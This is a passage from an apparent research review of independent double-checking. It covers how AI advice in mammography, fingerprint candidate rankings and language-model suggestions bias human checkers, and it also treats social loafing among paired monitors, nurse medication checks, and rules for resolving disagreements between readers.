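An organisation can show the output to both checkers from the start, to both after each has recorded a judgement, to only one of them, or to neither. The table applies the medians from Taib and colleagues' study to each arrangement, again assuming that either reader can recall a woman and that their misses are otherwise independent.

| Who sees the output | Missed by both, per 100 cancers the software missed | Main cost |
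|---|---|---|
| Both, from the start | 37 | The software can mislead both |
| Only one | 18 | One reader works without help |
| Both, after recording a judgement | 8 if the recorded judgements count, more if readers can withdraw them | An extra step for each reader |
| Neither | 8 | Someone must compare the results and settle more disagreements |

If neither checker sees the output, each produces an answer from the original material, and a coordinator or a program compares their answers with the machine's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports results from a programme that counted the software as a third reader alongside two radiologists. The radiologists flagged 105 of the 115 cancers found, and the software alone flagged the other ten. This arrangement also produced more cases for discussion, 2,264 compared with the 1,848 there would have been if the software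 had replaced one radiologist. Much then depends on how a consensus panel treats cases that only the software flagged.

Hiding the output can also deprive checkers of useful advice. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* covers 463,094 women screened in Germany, 260,739 of them with AI support. With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, 17.6% more than the 5.7 found without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The radiologists chose when to use the software, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the gain is large enough to take seriously.

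Whether showing readers the software's output improves detection depends on how often the software is wrong. In the worked example, showing it to both readers lowers their joint catch rate by 29 percentage points on the cancers the software misses. If the software misses 10% of all cancers, the readers' joint catch rate on the other 90% must rise by about 3 percentage points to make up for that. If it misses 30%, their catch rate on the rest must rise by about 12 points, which may not be possible for two good readers whose catch rate is already high.

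Showing the output to only one checker is an attractive compromise when either can stop a case. The checker who sees it can act on a correct warning, and the other can give an unaided opinion when the software has missed something. The unaided checker should not see the colleague's decision either, because the software may have influenced it. This argument would fail if both checkers had to object to stop a case, since a correct objection could then be blocked if the output misled just one of them.

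### The position of the match on a candidate list

Fingerprint examiners have to see the candidates, but a search system also tells them which one it ranks first. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, tested whether that ranking affects examiners. (AFIS stands for automated fingerprint identification system.)

The researchers took 160 latent prints of medium or low quality and made lists of 10 or 20 candidates for each. Most lists contained no true match. In the others, the researchers put the match first, second or third, well down the list, or last. Different examiners judged the same pair of prints at different positions. The researchers slipped the lists into the normal casework of 23 qualified examiners, who didn't know they were in a study. Each examiner had to compare every candidate, for a total of 55,200 comparisons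 across 3,680 lists.

Examiners failed to identify the true match in about 28% of the comparisons that included it. Position alone had no clear effect on this figure:

| Position of the true match | Missed |
|---|---|
| Top | 26.2% |
| Near the top | 28.3% |
| Near the bottom | 31.3% |
| Bottom | 26.3% |

Examiners spent the most time on the match when it was at the top of the list, and shorter comparisons were more likely to end in an error. In quick comparisons, examiners were more likely to miss a match lower down the list than one at the top, but this difference faded in longer comparisons. The study can't show that haste caused the errors, since an examiner may also decide quickly because a print looks unpromising.

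Examiners made 49 false identifications, mostly of the first or second candidate on the list. In 37 of these, the examiner had reported more than one match on the same list, which cannot be correct and suggests a slip with the mouse. The remaining 12 were also mostly near the top of the list.

Dror and Wertheim take this as evidence that the ranking itself misleads examiners. They point to false identifications on lists where the true match stood lower down, and argue that examiners who were just picking the most similar print would have picked the match. But the software had put the most similar wrong candidates near the top, so examiners who failed to recognise the true match would still have found the most convincing lookalikes there. Position and similarity probably both played a part, and the first experiment can't separate their effects.

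Requiring examiners to compare every candidate may have limited the damage. Some laboratories let examiners stop once they have made an identification, so a false match at the top of the list also ends the search before they reach the right person.

### Shuffling the list and hiding the scores

If the candidates appear in random order without scores, examiners have no reason to expect the match at the top. Shuffling the list separately for each examiner can also reduce shared errors. Two examiners who lose concentration towards the end of the same list will neglect the same candidates, but if their lists are in different random orders, a candidate at the bottom of one will usually be higher on the other. A verifier who receives only the chosen candidate needs a blind package instead.

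In their second experiment, Dror and Wertheim used new prints, keeping the software's order for some candidate lists and changing it for others. Examiners missed significantly more true matches on the reordered lists, which suggests that shuffling could do harm. But the lists still displayed scores, and the researchers had assigned candidates to those scores at random, so the average score beside a true match fell from 2,936 to 1,539. Examiners may have missed matches because they didn't expect to find one beside a low score. The experiment therefore shows the harm of shuffling candidates and displaying misleading scores beside them, which a laboratory would not do.

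A third experiment, again with new prints, found no overall effect of reordering on misses. Across the project, the scores had weaker effects than the ranking, although they influenced how long examiners looked. None of the three experiments gave examiners a shuffled list without scores, so they did not test the proposed remedy.

The time that shuffling adds is easier to work out. Most matches that a search system finds are its top candidate. In a shuffled list of 20, the match will be, on average, between tenth and eleventh place. An examiner who can stop after an identification would therefore make nine or ten extra comparisons for each match found, though one who must finish the list would make none.

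Dror and Wertheim say that listing candidates in random order would be simple to introduce, but that research had not yet shown it was warranted, because a good ranking might help examiners more than it biases them. The shuffling that Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest keeps some of that benefit, because candidates are still chosen for the list by rank.

### Advice before or after a first judgement

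Recording a judgement before seeing advice, as linear sequential unmasking requires for other information, should preserve at least one unaided opinion, though the checker may not stick to it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports a 2026 experiment led by Filippo Pesapane, a radiologist in Milan. Six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms in three sessions at least a month apart: alone, with AI advice, and with advice plus a heatmap, which colours the areas that contributed most to the AI's result. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images.

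| Wrong advice appeared | Followed without heatmaps | Followed with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Before the radiologist decided | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| After a first reading | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

The two rates in the first column measure different things, so their similarity doesn't show that the order hardly matters. When advice came first, the researchers counted readers who followed it, some of whom might have chosen the same wrong category alone. When advice came second, they counted only readers who abandoned a correct first reading, although the 180 cases included those first read incorrectly. If first readings were right about 86% of the time, as they were when these radiologists read unaltered cases alone, the 61 revisions came from about 155 correct readings, a rate of 39%.

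Even if the measures were the same, the study is too small to rule out a useful difference. If every reading is treated as independent, the gap of 2 percentage points is compatible with anything from an 8-point disadvantage to a 12-point advantage for showing advice second. With only six readers, the true uncertainty is greater. The experiment does show that plausible wrong advice can change trained radiologists' decisions in either order. It can't be used to estimate how often this happens in practice, where far fewer than 30% of recommendations should be wrong and far fewer than half of the women have cancer.

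The benefit of heatmaps is also uncertain. The heatmap session came last, when readers may have already learned to distrust the advice. Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads* that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a 2026 review of 14 studies, found that researchers still seldom test such explanations with readers.

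Choosing senior people as checkers only partly protects against wrong advice. In Pesapane's experiment, the two most experienced radiologists followed wrong advice in 30.0% of cases when it came first, compared with 41.7% for the two least experienced. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists, in which wrong advice cut the share of correct ratings from 82% to 46% even among the very experienced.

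Other experiments found that people who had committed to an answer rarely changed it. In the best-known early one, *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. One group saw the AI's results immediately, and the other recorded provisional answers first. Final answers agreed with the AI on 91% of findings in the first group and 89% in the second. On the findings with the most reliable reference answers, seeing the AI's results immediately made people more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%).

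The radiologists who saw the AI first also agreed more with one another. They scored 0.55 and the other group scored 0.49, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A manager could take the higher score as a sign of reliable checking, even though part of the agreement came from seeing the same AI advice.

Fogliato and colleagues found that people who had made a provisional judgement were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI. If first checkers can decide which cases need a second check, asking them for a provisional judgement could therefore reduce the number of second checks. A rule that sends every disagreement with the machine to a second person avoids this problem.

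In *Can Domain Experts Rely on AI Appropriately?* (2025), Chen, Liu and colleagues had eight radiologists diagnose prostate cancer from MRI scans before seeing an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they changed their diagnosis only 20.4% of the time, although the AI was more accurate overall. The veterinary radiologists changed 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI. Pesapane's readers changed their answers more often, perhaps because they could do so by moving one step on a scale, while the others had to reverse a yes or no.

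Stubbornness makes an individual somewhat less accurate but can help a group. Chen and colleagues took a majority vote of the eight radiologists' final answers. When each had made an independent diagnosis first, the vote was right in 73.3% of cases and the AI in 69.3%. In a later session where the AI's answer came first, the vote was right in 75.0% and the AI in 76.0%. This is consistent with early advice making people's errors overlap, but the evidence is weak because the later session used partly different cases and the radiologists had just received feedback on their performance. Voting also improved on the average radiologist by similar amounts in both sessions, about 7 percentage points in the first and 5 in the second.

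Automated advice can still help checkers who see it only after making their own judgment. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, ten trainee radiologists changed 9.7% of their classifications when they saw the AI's output after their own reading, and their sensitivity rose from 72.0% to 82.3%, measured against an expert panel. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, which pools studies of lung scans, found higher sensitivity whether readers saw the software's marks during their reading or afterwards, but could not compare the two directly.

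An organisation that shows checkers the machine's output only after they have made a first judgement should therefore keep both their first and final judgements. It can use the final judgements to benefit from the machine's output, and the first ones to see whether the two checkers agreed before the output could influence them. If both checkers contradicted the output at first but accepted it in the end, the case is worth reviewing again.

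### Who the second checker thinks produced the output

In some organisations, the machine checks first and a person checks second. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four radiologists the marks of an earlier reader, either a colleague or AI software. They told the radiologists which it was for half the cases.

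Second readers had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first reading when it came from the software rather than a colleague. Telling them the source increased their correction rate for first-reader errors from 13.6% to 19.1%. Final decisions were still less accurate after the software's readings than after a colleague's (80.8% against 85.0%) because the software raised more false alarms. Most of the extra corrections removed false alarms, so this scrutiny offers less protection against cancers the software misses.

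When a first checker accepts an automated output and passes it on under their own name, the second checker may treat any machine error in it as a colleague's opinion and question it less. The file should show which parts came from a machine, even when the check is open.

### Text, labels and data from language models

The same problem arises when people check data that AI has extracted from documents. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to compare greenhouse-gas figures, presented as AI extractions, with tables in company reports. Some participants only had to mark wrong figures, while others also had to correct them. The extra work led people to make fewer corrections and accept more wrong figures. People sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than enthusiasts, and a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

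If rejecting a figure takes more work than accepting it, both checkers have the same incentive to accept it. Asking each to type the figure from the source table, whether or not they agree with the AI's version, would make both choices equal work and produce answers that software can compare. Beck and colleagues also caution that agreement between people who saw the same suggestion can make the data look better than they are.

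Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) show in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* that this effect can be large even with five checkers. They recruited 410 people to label themes, such as reasons for getting vaccinated, in excerpts from community conversations. Five people labelled each excerpt separately, and a label counted if at least three chose it. Some groups saw a language model's suggested labels, which they could accept or reject.

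People adopted so many suggestions that the majority labels moved significantly towards the model's. They didn't work any faster, but they felt more confident. When the researchers graded the model against the majority labels, its measured performance rose because those labels included some of its own suggestions. The shift shows that a vote among five people who never saw one another's answers can still reflect a shared source, though it doesn't prove that people accepted errors, since the labels were matters of interpretation.

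Adding more checkers can make a wrong label more likely to be accepted. If each person has a 20% chance of accepting a wrong label, a majority of five will accept it about 6% of the time. If seeing the machine's suggestion raises each person's chance to 60%, the majority will accept it 68% of the time, more often than one person would. An organisation that uses human labels to test a model should have people label at least a sample without seeing the model's answers.

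Before checkers see the output, they should record both their classification and the action they recommend. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists saw wrong estimates of cancer risk from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the correct BI-RADS category, they still changed what they would do for the patient to fit the wrong estimate. If they had recorded only the category, these cases would have looked like successful checks.

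Long texts are harder to check blind than numbers or labels. Having two people each summarize a 60-page contract would defeat the purpose of using a language model. As a partial solution, one checker can read the contract before seeing the machine's draft, list the dates, sums and obligations that any summary must contain, and then compare the list with the draft. The other can start from the draft and trace each statement back to the contract. The first method is better at finding omissions and the second at finding invented details, so the two checkers are less likely to miss the same error.

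## Keeping both checkers attentive and their checks separate

Giving two checkers separate files does little good if either barely looks. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews what makes social loafing, or reduced effort in shared work, more likely: nobody can tell who contributed what, the partner is good at the job, or one person's work merely duplicates the other's. A second check can easily meet all three conditions. But people may also try harder when working with someone else, either to make up for a weak partner (social compensation) or to outperform a colleague when others can see who did what.

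### Two people watching the same machine

The clearest evidence of loafing comes from experiments in which two people monitor an automated process at the same time. *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports an experiment in which 36 people, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. They ordered supplies, changed the coolant and watched an automated system that diagnosed the state of each reaction chamber and chose how to respond. They had to click on two readings to check a diagnosis. Some participants had sole charge of everything. The researchers told the others that a partner at a neighbouring desk was also watching the automated system, and that only the pair's joint result would count.

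People working alone made an average of 112 full checks out of a possible 144. Those with a partner made 85, about 25% fewer, which is a medium to large effect by the usual conventions (partial eta squared 0.13, where 0.06 is medium and 0.14 is large). The gap widened over the session, as people working alone made slightly more checks and those with a partner slightly fewer. Between them, partners checked 125 different diagnoses, but their lead of 13 over a single person could be due to chance (p = 0.18).

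Cymek and colleagues conclude that loafing can fully cancel the benefit of a second person, but their figures are also consistent with a partial loss. If both partners had worked as hard as the people working alone, and had chosen independently what to check, they would have covered about 137 diagnoses. The pairs therefore lost roughly half of the possible gain to loafing, and the study was too small to show whether the other half was real. The automated system made no mistakes during the session, so the experiment measured effort rather than errors caught.

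Cymek (2018), in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*, measured how many errors people caught in two experiments with a similar mix of tasks. People who shared the monitoring and expected only a team result found 25% fewer automation failures than people working alone, and the two partners together did no better than one person. Pairs who expected feedback on their individual performance after the session monitored about as well as people working alone, and as a team they found more failures.

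A drop of this size would remove most of the benefit of the second check in the earlier example, where two independent checkers who each catch 80% of 200 errors let 8 through. If each caught a quarter fewer, or 60%, they would let 32 through, compared with 40 for one careful person. The better the checkers are, the smaller the drop that would cancel the benefit entirely. For people who catch more than about 89% of errors alone, a 25% drop would make the pair worse than one of them working alone, even if their misses were independent.

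Swain and Guttmann knew of no case in which the first person's reduced effort cancelled out what the second person caught. The 2018 experiments come close, although both people watched at the same time and both put in less effort.

### Checking after a colleague

The second check usually follows the first, and the second checker's effort seems to depend on what that person can see. Cymek describes two experiments by Cymek and Manzey (2022) in which people checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. First checkers kept up their effort in both experiments. Second checkers did too when the software withheld the first checker's verdicts. When they could see those verdicts, and the first checker appeared highly reliable, they did far less checking. They also missed more defects than people working alone, and they did not put the effort they saved into the work for which they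 alone were responsible. Even so, pairs in which the second checker saw the verdicts found more defects than one person did.

Cymek's 2024 experiments tested whether the same happens when people have only one task. In each experiment, about 60 people searched noisy images, made to resemble mammograms, for the letter E while ignoring the letter F. The images were blurred, and participants moved a small window over them to bring each part into focus, so the software could record where they looked and for how long. The 320 images contained only 36 targets, nine in each quarter of the session. For targets, the table gives averages per quarter for the blind experiment and results from the last quarter for the open one.

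| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector | Pair combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind: targets found, of 9 | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 | 6.38 |
| Open: targets found, of 9 | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 | 6.06 |
| Open: seconds per image | 7.62 | 8.89 | 7.02 | 16.04 |
| Open: false alarms in 320 images | 1.58 | 3.84 | 0.42 | 4.28 |

The blind experiment showed no loafing by either inspector. Pairs found 71% of the targets, while people working alone found 40%. The two inspectors' own catch rates predict 73% for a pair whose misses are fully independent, so their actual misses were barely correlated (r is about 0.07). This is close to ideal for a blind check, though the partners were strangers with no shared habits or loyalties.

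In the open experiment, second inspectors saw marks that they believed their partner had made, but a script had placed them on every target in the first three quarters of the session and on none in the last. Second inspectors spent about a fifth less time on each image than first inspectors. The differences in time between these two groups and a third group, people working alone, were large by the usual conventions (partial eta squared 0.16). But second inspectors spent only 8% less time than people working alone, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the gap between first and second inspectors arose because first inspectors, who knew a colleague would see their marks, searched longer than people working alone. That difference also fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

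Cymek points out that pairs did almost equally well in both experiments and sees neither design as clearly better. This is weak evidence about open checks at work, because the second inspectors never saw their real partners' marks. The pair's score for the open experiment combines the results of two people who were both searching unmarked images in the last quarter. The script also placed no false marks, so second inspectors could not copy a colleague's false alarm the way the English mammogram readers did.

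How carefully a second person checks seems to depend heavily on how reliable the first checker is. Cymek describes a 1997 experiment by Conte and Jacobs in which people spent less time checking a document and missed more errors when a highly reliable person had already reviewed it, but not when the earlier reviewer was less reliable.

In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) studied people who examined ultrasound images of a copper part for cracks and pores. First inspectors who knew that someone would check their work put in as much effort as when they worked alone. Bertović told some second inspectors that their predecessor was highly experienced, but they could see that this person had found only 66% of the flaws. They performed better, though Bertović had expected to find loafing among the inspectors.

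These experiments suggest that second checkers respond more to the work they see than to a colleague's reputation. In an open check, the better the first checker is, the less carefully the second is likely to look, so a trusted colleague's rare mistakes are the most likely to be missed. In a blind check, the second checker doesn't see the first checker's long run of correct decisions, although people who work together will still know who is good at the job.

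A reliable machine can have the same effect as a reliable colleague. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students inspected images of circuit boards for scratches, cracked components and soldering faults. Some worked alone, and others received boards that a robot arm had supposedly inspected and marked. The robot's marks were all correct for three-quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.23 of those five, and people working after the robot found 3.30, a difference close to a medium effect (r = 0.29, where r is the effect size, not the overlap between two checkers). Working after the robot raised the miss rate from 15% to 34%.

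Yet the two groups spent the same time searching, uncovered the same share of each board and felt equally responsible for the task. Cymek and colleagues think those working after the robot looked without really taking in what they saw. The cause may have been automation bias rather than social loafing, because the robot's marks could have biased even someone who didn't feel part of a team. Either way, a log showing that a checker spent a normal amount of time on every page doesn't prove that they examined it.

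### How separation erodes on hospital wards

Laboratories use partitions and software to keep two people's findings apart, but nurses on a ward have to do this themselves while handling the same vial and syringe. At the children's hospital in Sydney, nurses carried out only 1% of the required double checks independently, even though the policy explained at length why independence mattered and included a flow chart of each nurse's role.

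Where the policy required a double check, errors were about as common with one (72 per 100 doses) as without (71 per 100). The researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy as an error, except wrong timing. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the data are compatible with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher. The comparison is imprecise because only 231 doses lacked a complete check. It also provides almost no evidence about independent checks, since the observers saw only 36 of them.

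The results were better when double-checking was optional. Nurses double-checked 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the policy did not require it, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, perhaps because they were unsure about something. Nurses may pay more attention to a check when one of them has a real doubt than when a rule requires it. But they were also more likely to choose a check when they weren't multitasking, so calmer conditions could explain some of the difference, even after adjustment.

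Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes of the second nurse's time, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses, not counting the time spent finding that nurse. The researchers estimated that double checks across the whole hospital took 133 nurse-hours a day, or almost 17 eight-hour shifts, and cost about 2.7 million Australian dollars a year.

To judge whether that is worthwhile, a hospital needs to know how many errors the checks prevent. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study that recorded 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The difference is about one error per 1,160 doses. At 6.4 minutes a check, preventing one error would take about 124 hours of a second nurse's time. This figure is only an illustration, because the two studies clearly counted errors in very different ways.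 Whether the time is well spent also depends on the severity of the error prevented, which could be anything from a late vitamin tablet to a fatal overdose.

Zhao and colleagues reviewed ten studies of what makes nurses more or less likely to double-check. In a survey of 48 nurses at a British children's hospital, 85% named interruptions as a barrier and 65% said that a second nurse was often unavailable. Elsewhere, junior nurses were reluctant to challenge senior ones. Newly qualified nurses in Australia double-checked 97% of the time while preparing medicines but only 80% at the bedside, because colleagues were already in the medication room and going to the patient together took an extra trip. Nurses in another study were more likely to double-check when they had less confidence in a colleague, much like the document checkers in Conte and Jacobs's study.

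Nurses sometimes skip useful steps of a double check. At a British children's hospital, they completed most steps more than 90% of the time but independently calculated the dose in only 30% of cases. A separate calculation, like a separate count of pills, is one of the few steps the second nurse can do without seeing a colleague's answer.

Two people can go through a step together and both miss a mistake in it. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors were already present when two nurses double-checked the medicine, and all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong without noticing the error. With only 29 errors, the true catch rate could still be as high as about 10%. An emergency is also a harsh test, and the same nurses might do better on a quiet ward.

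Research on medication checks has rarely separated independent checks from those in which nurses share information. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found that only three reported whether and how they distinguished the two. Of the three good-quality studies, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link and one measured only how often nurses double-checked. The review therefore can't show whether double checks fail because a second person adds little or because nurses seldom do them as intended.

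### What an independent check adds in a simulation

Simulations can answer that question better because researchers can plant errors and tell nurses how to check. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checking. Seven of the 21 double-checking pairs found the planted errors, compared with two of the 22 single-checking pairs.

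In a larger randomised trial from 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals prepared and gave medicines in 41 two-hour simulations. Each pair used single checks for some sets of medicines and independent double checks for others, in random order. The nurses had 640 opportunities to detect an error across 1,160 doses. The last column of the table shows the expected catch rate if both nurses performed as well as they did alone and their misses were independent.

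| | Single check | Independent double check | Expected with full independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |

Overall, adding a second nurse gave about half the gain expected from independent checks. If both nurses had tried as hard as they did alone, r would be about 0.5, which is high dependence on the THERP scale. But experienced nurses came close to the result expected from full independence, while early-career nurses gained nothing from the second check.

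Part of the early-career nurses' shortfall came from the first checker. These nurses caught 26% more errors when checking alone than when they were the first checker of a pair. If they caught 73% alone, they would have caught about 58% as first checkers. That drop by itself would lower the expected result for the pair from 93% to 89%. If the second checker's performance fell just as much, the expected result would be 82%, still well above the 67% recorded in the trial.

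Something else must explain the rest. On these figures, second checkers caught only about 9 of every 42 errors that got past an early-career first checker. Perhaps those errors were hard for everyone to spot, or a nurse noticed something and did not speak up. Chance could also have contributed, since the true detection rate for these double checks could be anywhere from about 57% to 75%. The calculation is also rough, because the published figures come from different statistical comparisons and the two nurses in a pair may have had different levels of experience.

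The experienced nurses' large gain also calls for some caution, because they caught fewer errors alone than the early-career nurses did and so had more room to improve. Experience may help people work separately and speak up when results differ, but the trial doesn't show that experienced nurses are better checkers in general.

An independent double check took about five minutes longer per set of medicines than a single check. The researchers doubt that hospitals should require it everywhere and suggest that improving nurses' skill at checking alone may do more good. This is well supported for early-career nurses, but for experienced nurses, a rise from 63% to 83% could easily justify the extra five minutes when the medicine is dangerous.

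### Which remedies researchers have tested

**Individual feedback** has the best support. The 2018 experiments support it, and so does *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel, 2013), which compared people who worked alone, people who shared the monitoring, and people who shared it knowing that the researchers would track each person's performance and report it back. Those who shared the monitoring without expecting feedback checked significantly less than the other two groups and missed more unexpected failures. But the 2013 experiment had only 46 participants, and in both projects people monitored a machine at the same time, so neither tested feedback for a second checker who works after a colleague.

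People in these experiments increased their effort because they expected feedback at the end of a single session, but a workplace has to keep providing it. The most useful figure to report is the share of known errors that each person caught, which an organisation can get from planted errors or from cases where the correct answer later became known. Reporting how often a checker agrees with colleagues would reward copying, and reporting how many items they examined would reward looking at items without properly checking them, as the circuit-board inspectors seem to have done.

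**Withholding the first decision** also has experimental support, since second checkers loafed in an open experiment but not in the matching blind one. However, Cymek and Manzey ran these as separate experiments rather than randomly assigning people to a blind or an open check within one experiment. The Sydney study shows how hard the rule is to follow when it depends on two busy people not talking to each other.

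**Separate times and places** have not been tested on their own. In the 2016 monitoring experiment, partners sat on either side of a partition and were told not to talk, but they still made fewer checks. Separating people therefore doesn't prevent loafing, but it can stop one person from telling the other what to find. A ward can't leave a prepared syringe unattended for a colleague to examine an hour later, but it could have each nurse calculate the dose alone, from the prescription and the patient's weight, before they meet to check the syringe. Software can easily send the same scan, fingerprint or document to two people on different days.

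**Individual records** are also untested as a separate measure, though first inspectors in Cymek's open experiment may have searched for longer because a colleague would see their marks. An organisation could aim for the same effect in a blind check by telling both people that someone will later compare their results. For a dose check, this requires each person to enter the dose separately, with the software hiding the first entry until the second person has saved theirs, because two signatures under one dose show only that two people were present.

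**Named responsibility** has less evidence behind it. Cymek suggests emphasising each person's accountability for the outcome, but none of the loafing experiments described here tested that alone. The circuit-board inspectors who worked after the robot said they felt responsible and still missed more defects, so appealing to people's sense of responsibility may not be enough. Specifying what each person must examine is probably more useful. In the English hospital where nurses thought the second signature covered only the contents of the bag, a line reading "pump rate checked by" would have made the missing check visible. However, an item with only one person's name beside it has had only one check.

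Hospitals have tried reminders, training with feedback, and audits based on barcode scans. Zhao and colleagues found only four studies of such efforts. The studies reported that nurses followed the rules more often, but the evaluations were limited and inconsistent. Better compliance would not have solved the problem in Sydney, where nurses already completed 93.5% of the required checks.

Reducing the number of second checks may do more to protect the ones that remain. Nurses in Dutch hospitals reported that barcode systems could handle five of the seven steps in their double check by comparing scanned data with the patient's record. A second nurse would have more time for the steps a scanner can't do, such as working out a difficult dose. But the hospital would rely on another machine for the other five, and would need to make sure a wrong entry in the record didn't get past the scanner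 and both nurses.

An organisation that gives only some outputs a second check could also avoid telling first checkers which ones. They would then have less reason to count on a colleague to catch their mistakes. This is a guess based on how loafing works. An organisation could test it by planting the same errors in two batches of work, announcing the second check for only one batch, and comparing how many errors the first checkers catch in each.

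## Settling disagreements between checkers

Two attentive people working separately will sometimes disagree, so an organisation needs a rule for what to do then. It can act if either person flags the output, act only if both do, send the case to a third person, or have the two discuss it until they agree. As the Dutch and English screening programmes showed, this rule can largely determine whether a blind check catches more errors or raises fewer false alarms.

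### The same disagreements under different rules

Norwegian records show that different rules for settling disagreements can produce very different results. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women. Two radiologists had separately scored each woman's mammograms from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either gave a score of 2 or more, the two discussed the case and consulted a third radiologist if they couldn't agree. The published totals can be used to estimate roughly what would have happened if the same scores had been handled under two simpler rules.

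| Rule | Women recalled | Cancers found at screening |
|---|---|---|
| Recall if either flags | 50,022 (10.3%) | 3,024 to 3,418 |
| Recall only if both flag | 14,204 (2.9%) | 2,327 to 2,381 |
| Discuss every flag, as the programme did | 19,780 (4.1%) | 3,024 |

The higher figures include cancers diagnosed later, between screenings or at the next one, in women who were not recalled after the meetings. Some of those cancers were probably invisible at the first screening or had not yet developed. Recalling women only when both radiologists flagged them would have missed 23% of the cancers the programme found. With discussion, the programme found all of these cancers and made about 40% of the recalls it would have made if one radiologist's flag had been enough.

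The table makes the "either" rule look worse than it would be in practice. The radiologists knew that a score of 2, "probably benign", would only start a discussion. If every 2 had sent a woman to hospital, they would surely have given fewer 2s. In the Dutch programme, where one reader's flag is enough for a recall, *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* reports that blind second readers added 612 recalls to the first readers' 2,928 among 99,013 women. Of those 612 women, 82 had cancer, so there were six or seven false alarms for each extra cancer. An organisation that changes its rule should therefore expect its checkers to change what they flag, and should measure their performance again.

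Sending disagreements to a third person who works blind gives the same result as a majority vote among three people, because a third vote can't change the outcome when the first two agree. In the earlier worked example, each checker caught 80% of wrong outputs and rejected 5% of correct ones. With an independent third person of the same ability, the process would miss 21 of 200 wrong outputs and reject 71 of 9,800 correct ones, compared with 40 and 490 for one checker. Neither of the simpler rules improves both figures. The real gain will usually be smaller, since the cases on which two people disagree tend to be harder than average.

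### Third opinions in England and Ireland

*Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (2018) reports how arbitration affected recall among 805,206 women screened at 33 English centres over one year. The first readers wanted to recall 4.76% of the women. Recalling everyone whom either reader flagged would have raised this to 6.19%, but arbitration cut it to 4.08%. That was 14% fewer women than the first readers alone would have recalled. Of the 7,055 cancers found, 627 had been flagged only by the second reader.

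Those 627 cancers overstate the gain, because arbitration also removed 16,994 women from the list, some of whom the first reader was right to recall. In Norway, about 1.3% of the women whom the meetings dismissed were diagnosed with cancer by the end of the next screening. Even at twice that rate, arbitration in England would have dismissed about 440 women with cancer, some of whom only the second reader had flagged. The second reader and arbitration together therefore probably found more cancers than the first reader would have found alone, with fewer recalls.

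The extra cancers were less advanced on average. About 31% were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts, compared with 22% of the other cancers. The invasive ones were smaller and had spread to fewer lymph nodes. Second readers may be catching cancers early, when treatment works best, but some of these cancers might never have caused harm, so the number of extra cancers alone doesn't show how much the women benefited.

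In the Irish programme, three to five radiologists met every two weeks to review disagreements, and the group could include the original readers. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does double reading mammography make sense?* reports that 1.3% of 187,333 screenings at a Dublin centre between 2010 and 2014 went to these meetings. The radiologists referred 40% of these women for further tests and returned the rest to routine screening. These referrals accounted for 9.4% of all cancers the centre diagnosed.

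Radiology Business' *More proof that US radiologists must abandon the 'single-reader paradigm'* gives the numbers behind those percentages. Readers discussed 2,565 women at the meetings and found 108 cancers. Of the women who returned for their next screening, 12 had cancer at the spot that first raised concern, and the report also lists eight missed interval cancers. If the centre had recalled every woman discussed, it would have sent about 1,540 more women to hospital to find at most those 20 cancers, or 77 women per cancer. The Norwegian figures give almost the same ratio. But the Irish centre's records of interval cancers were poor, so the readers may have missed more than 20.

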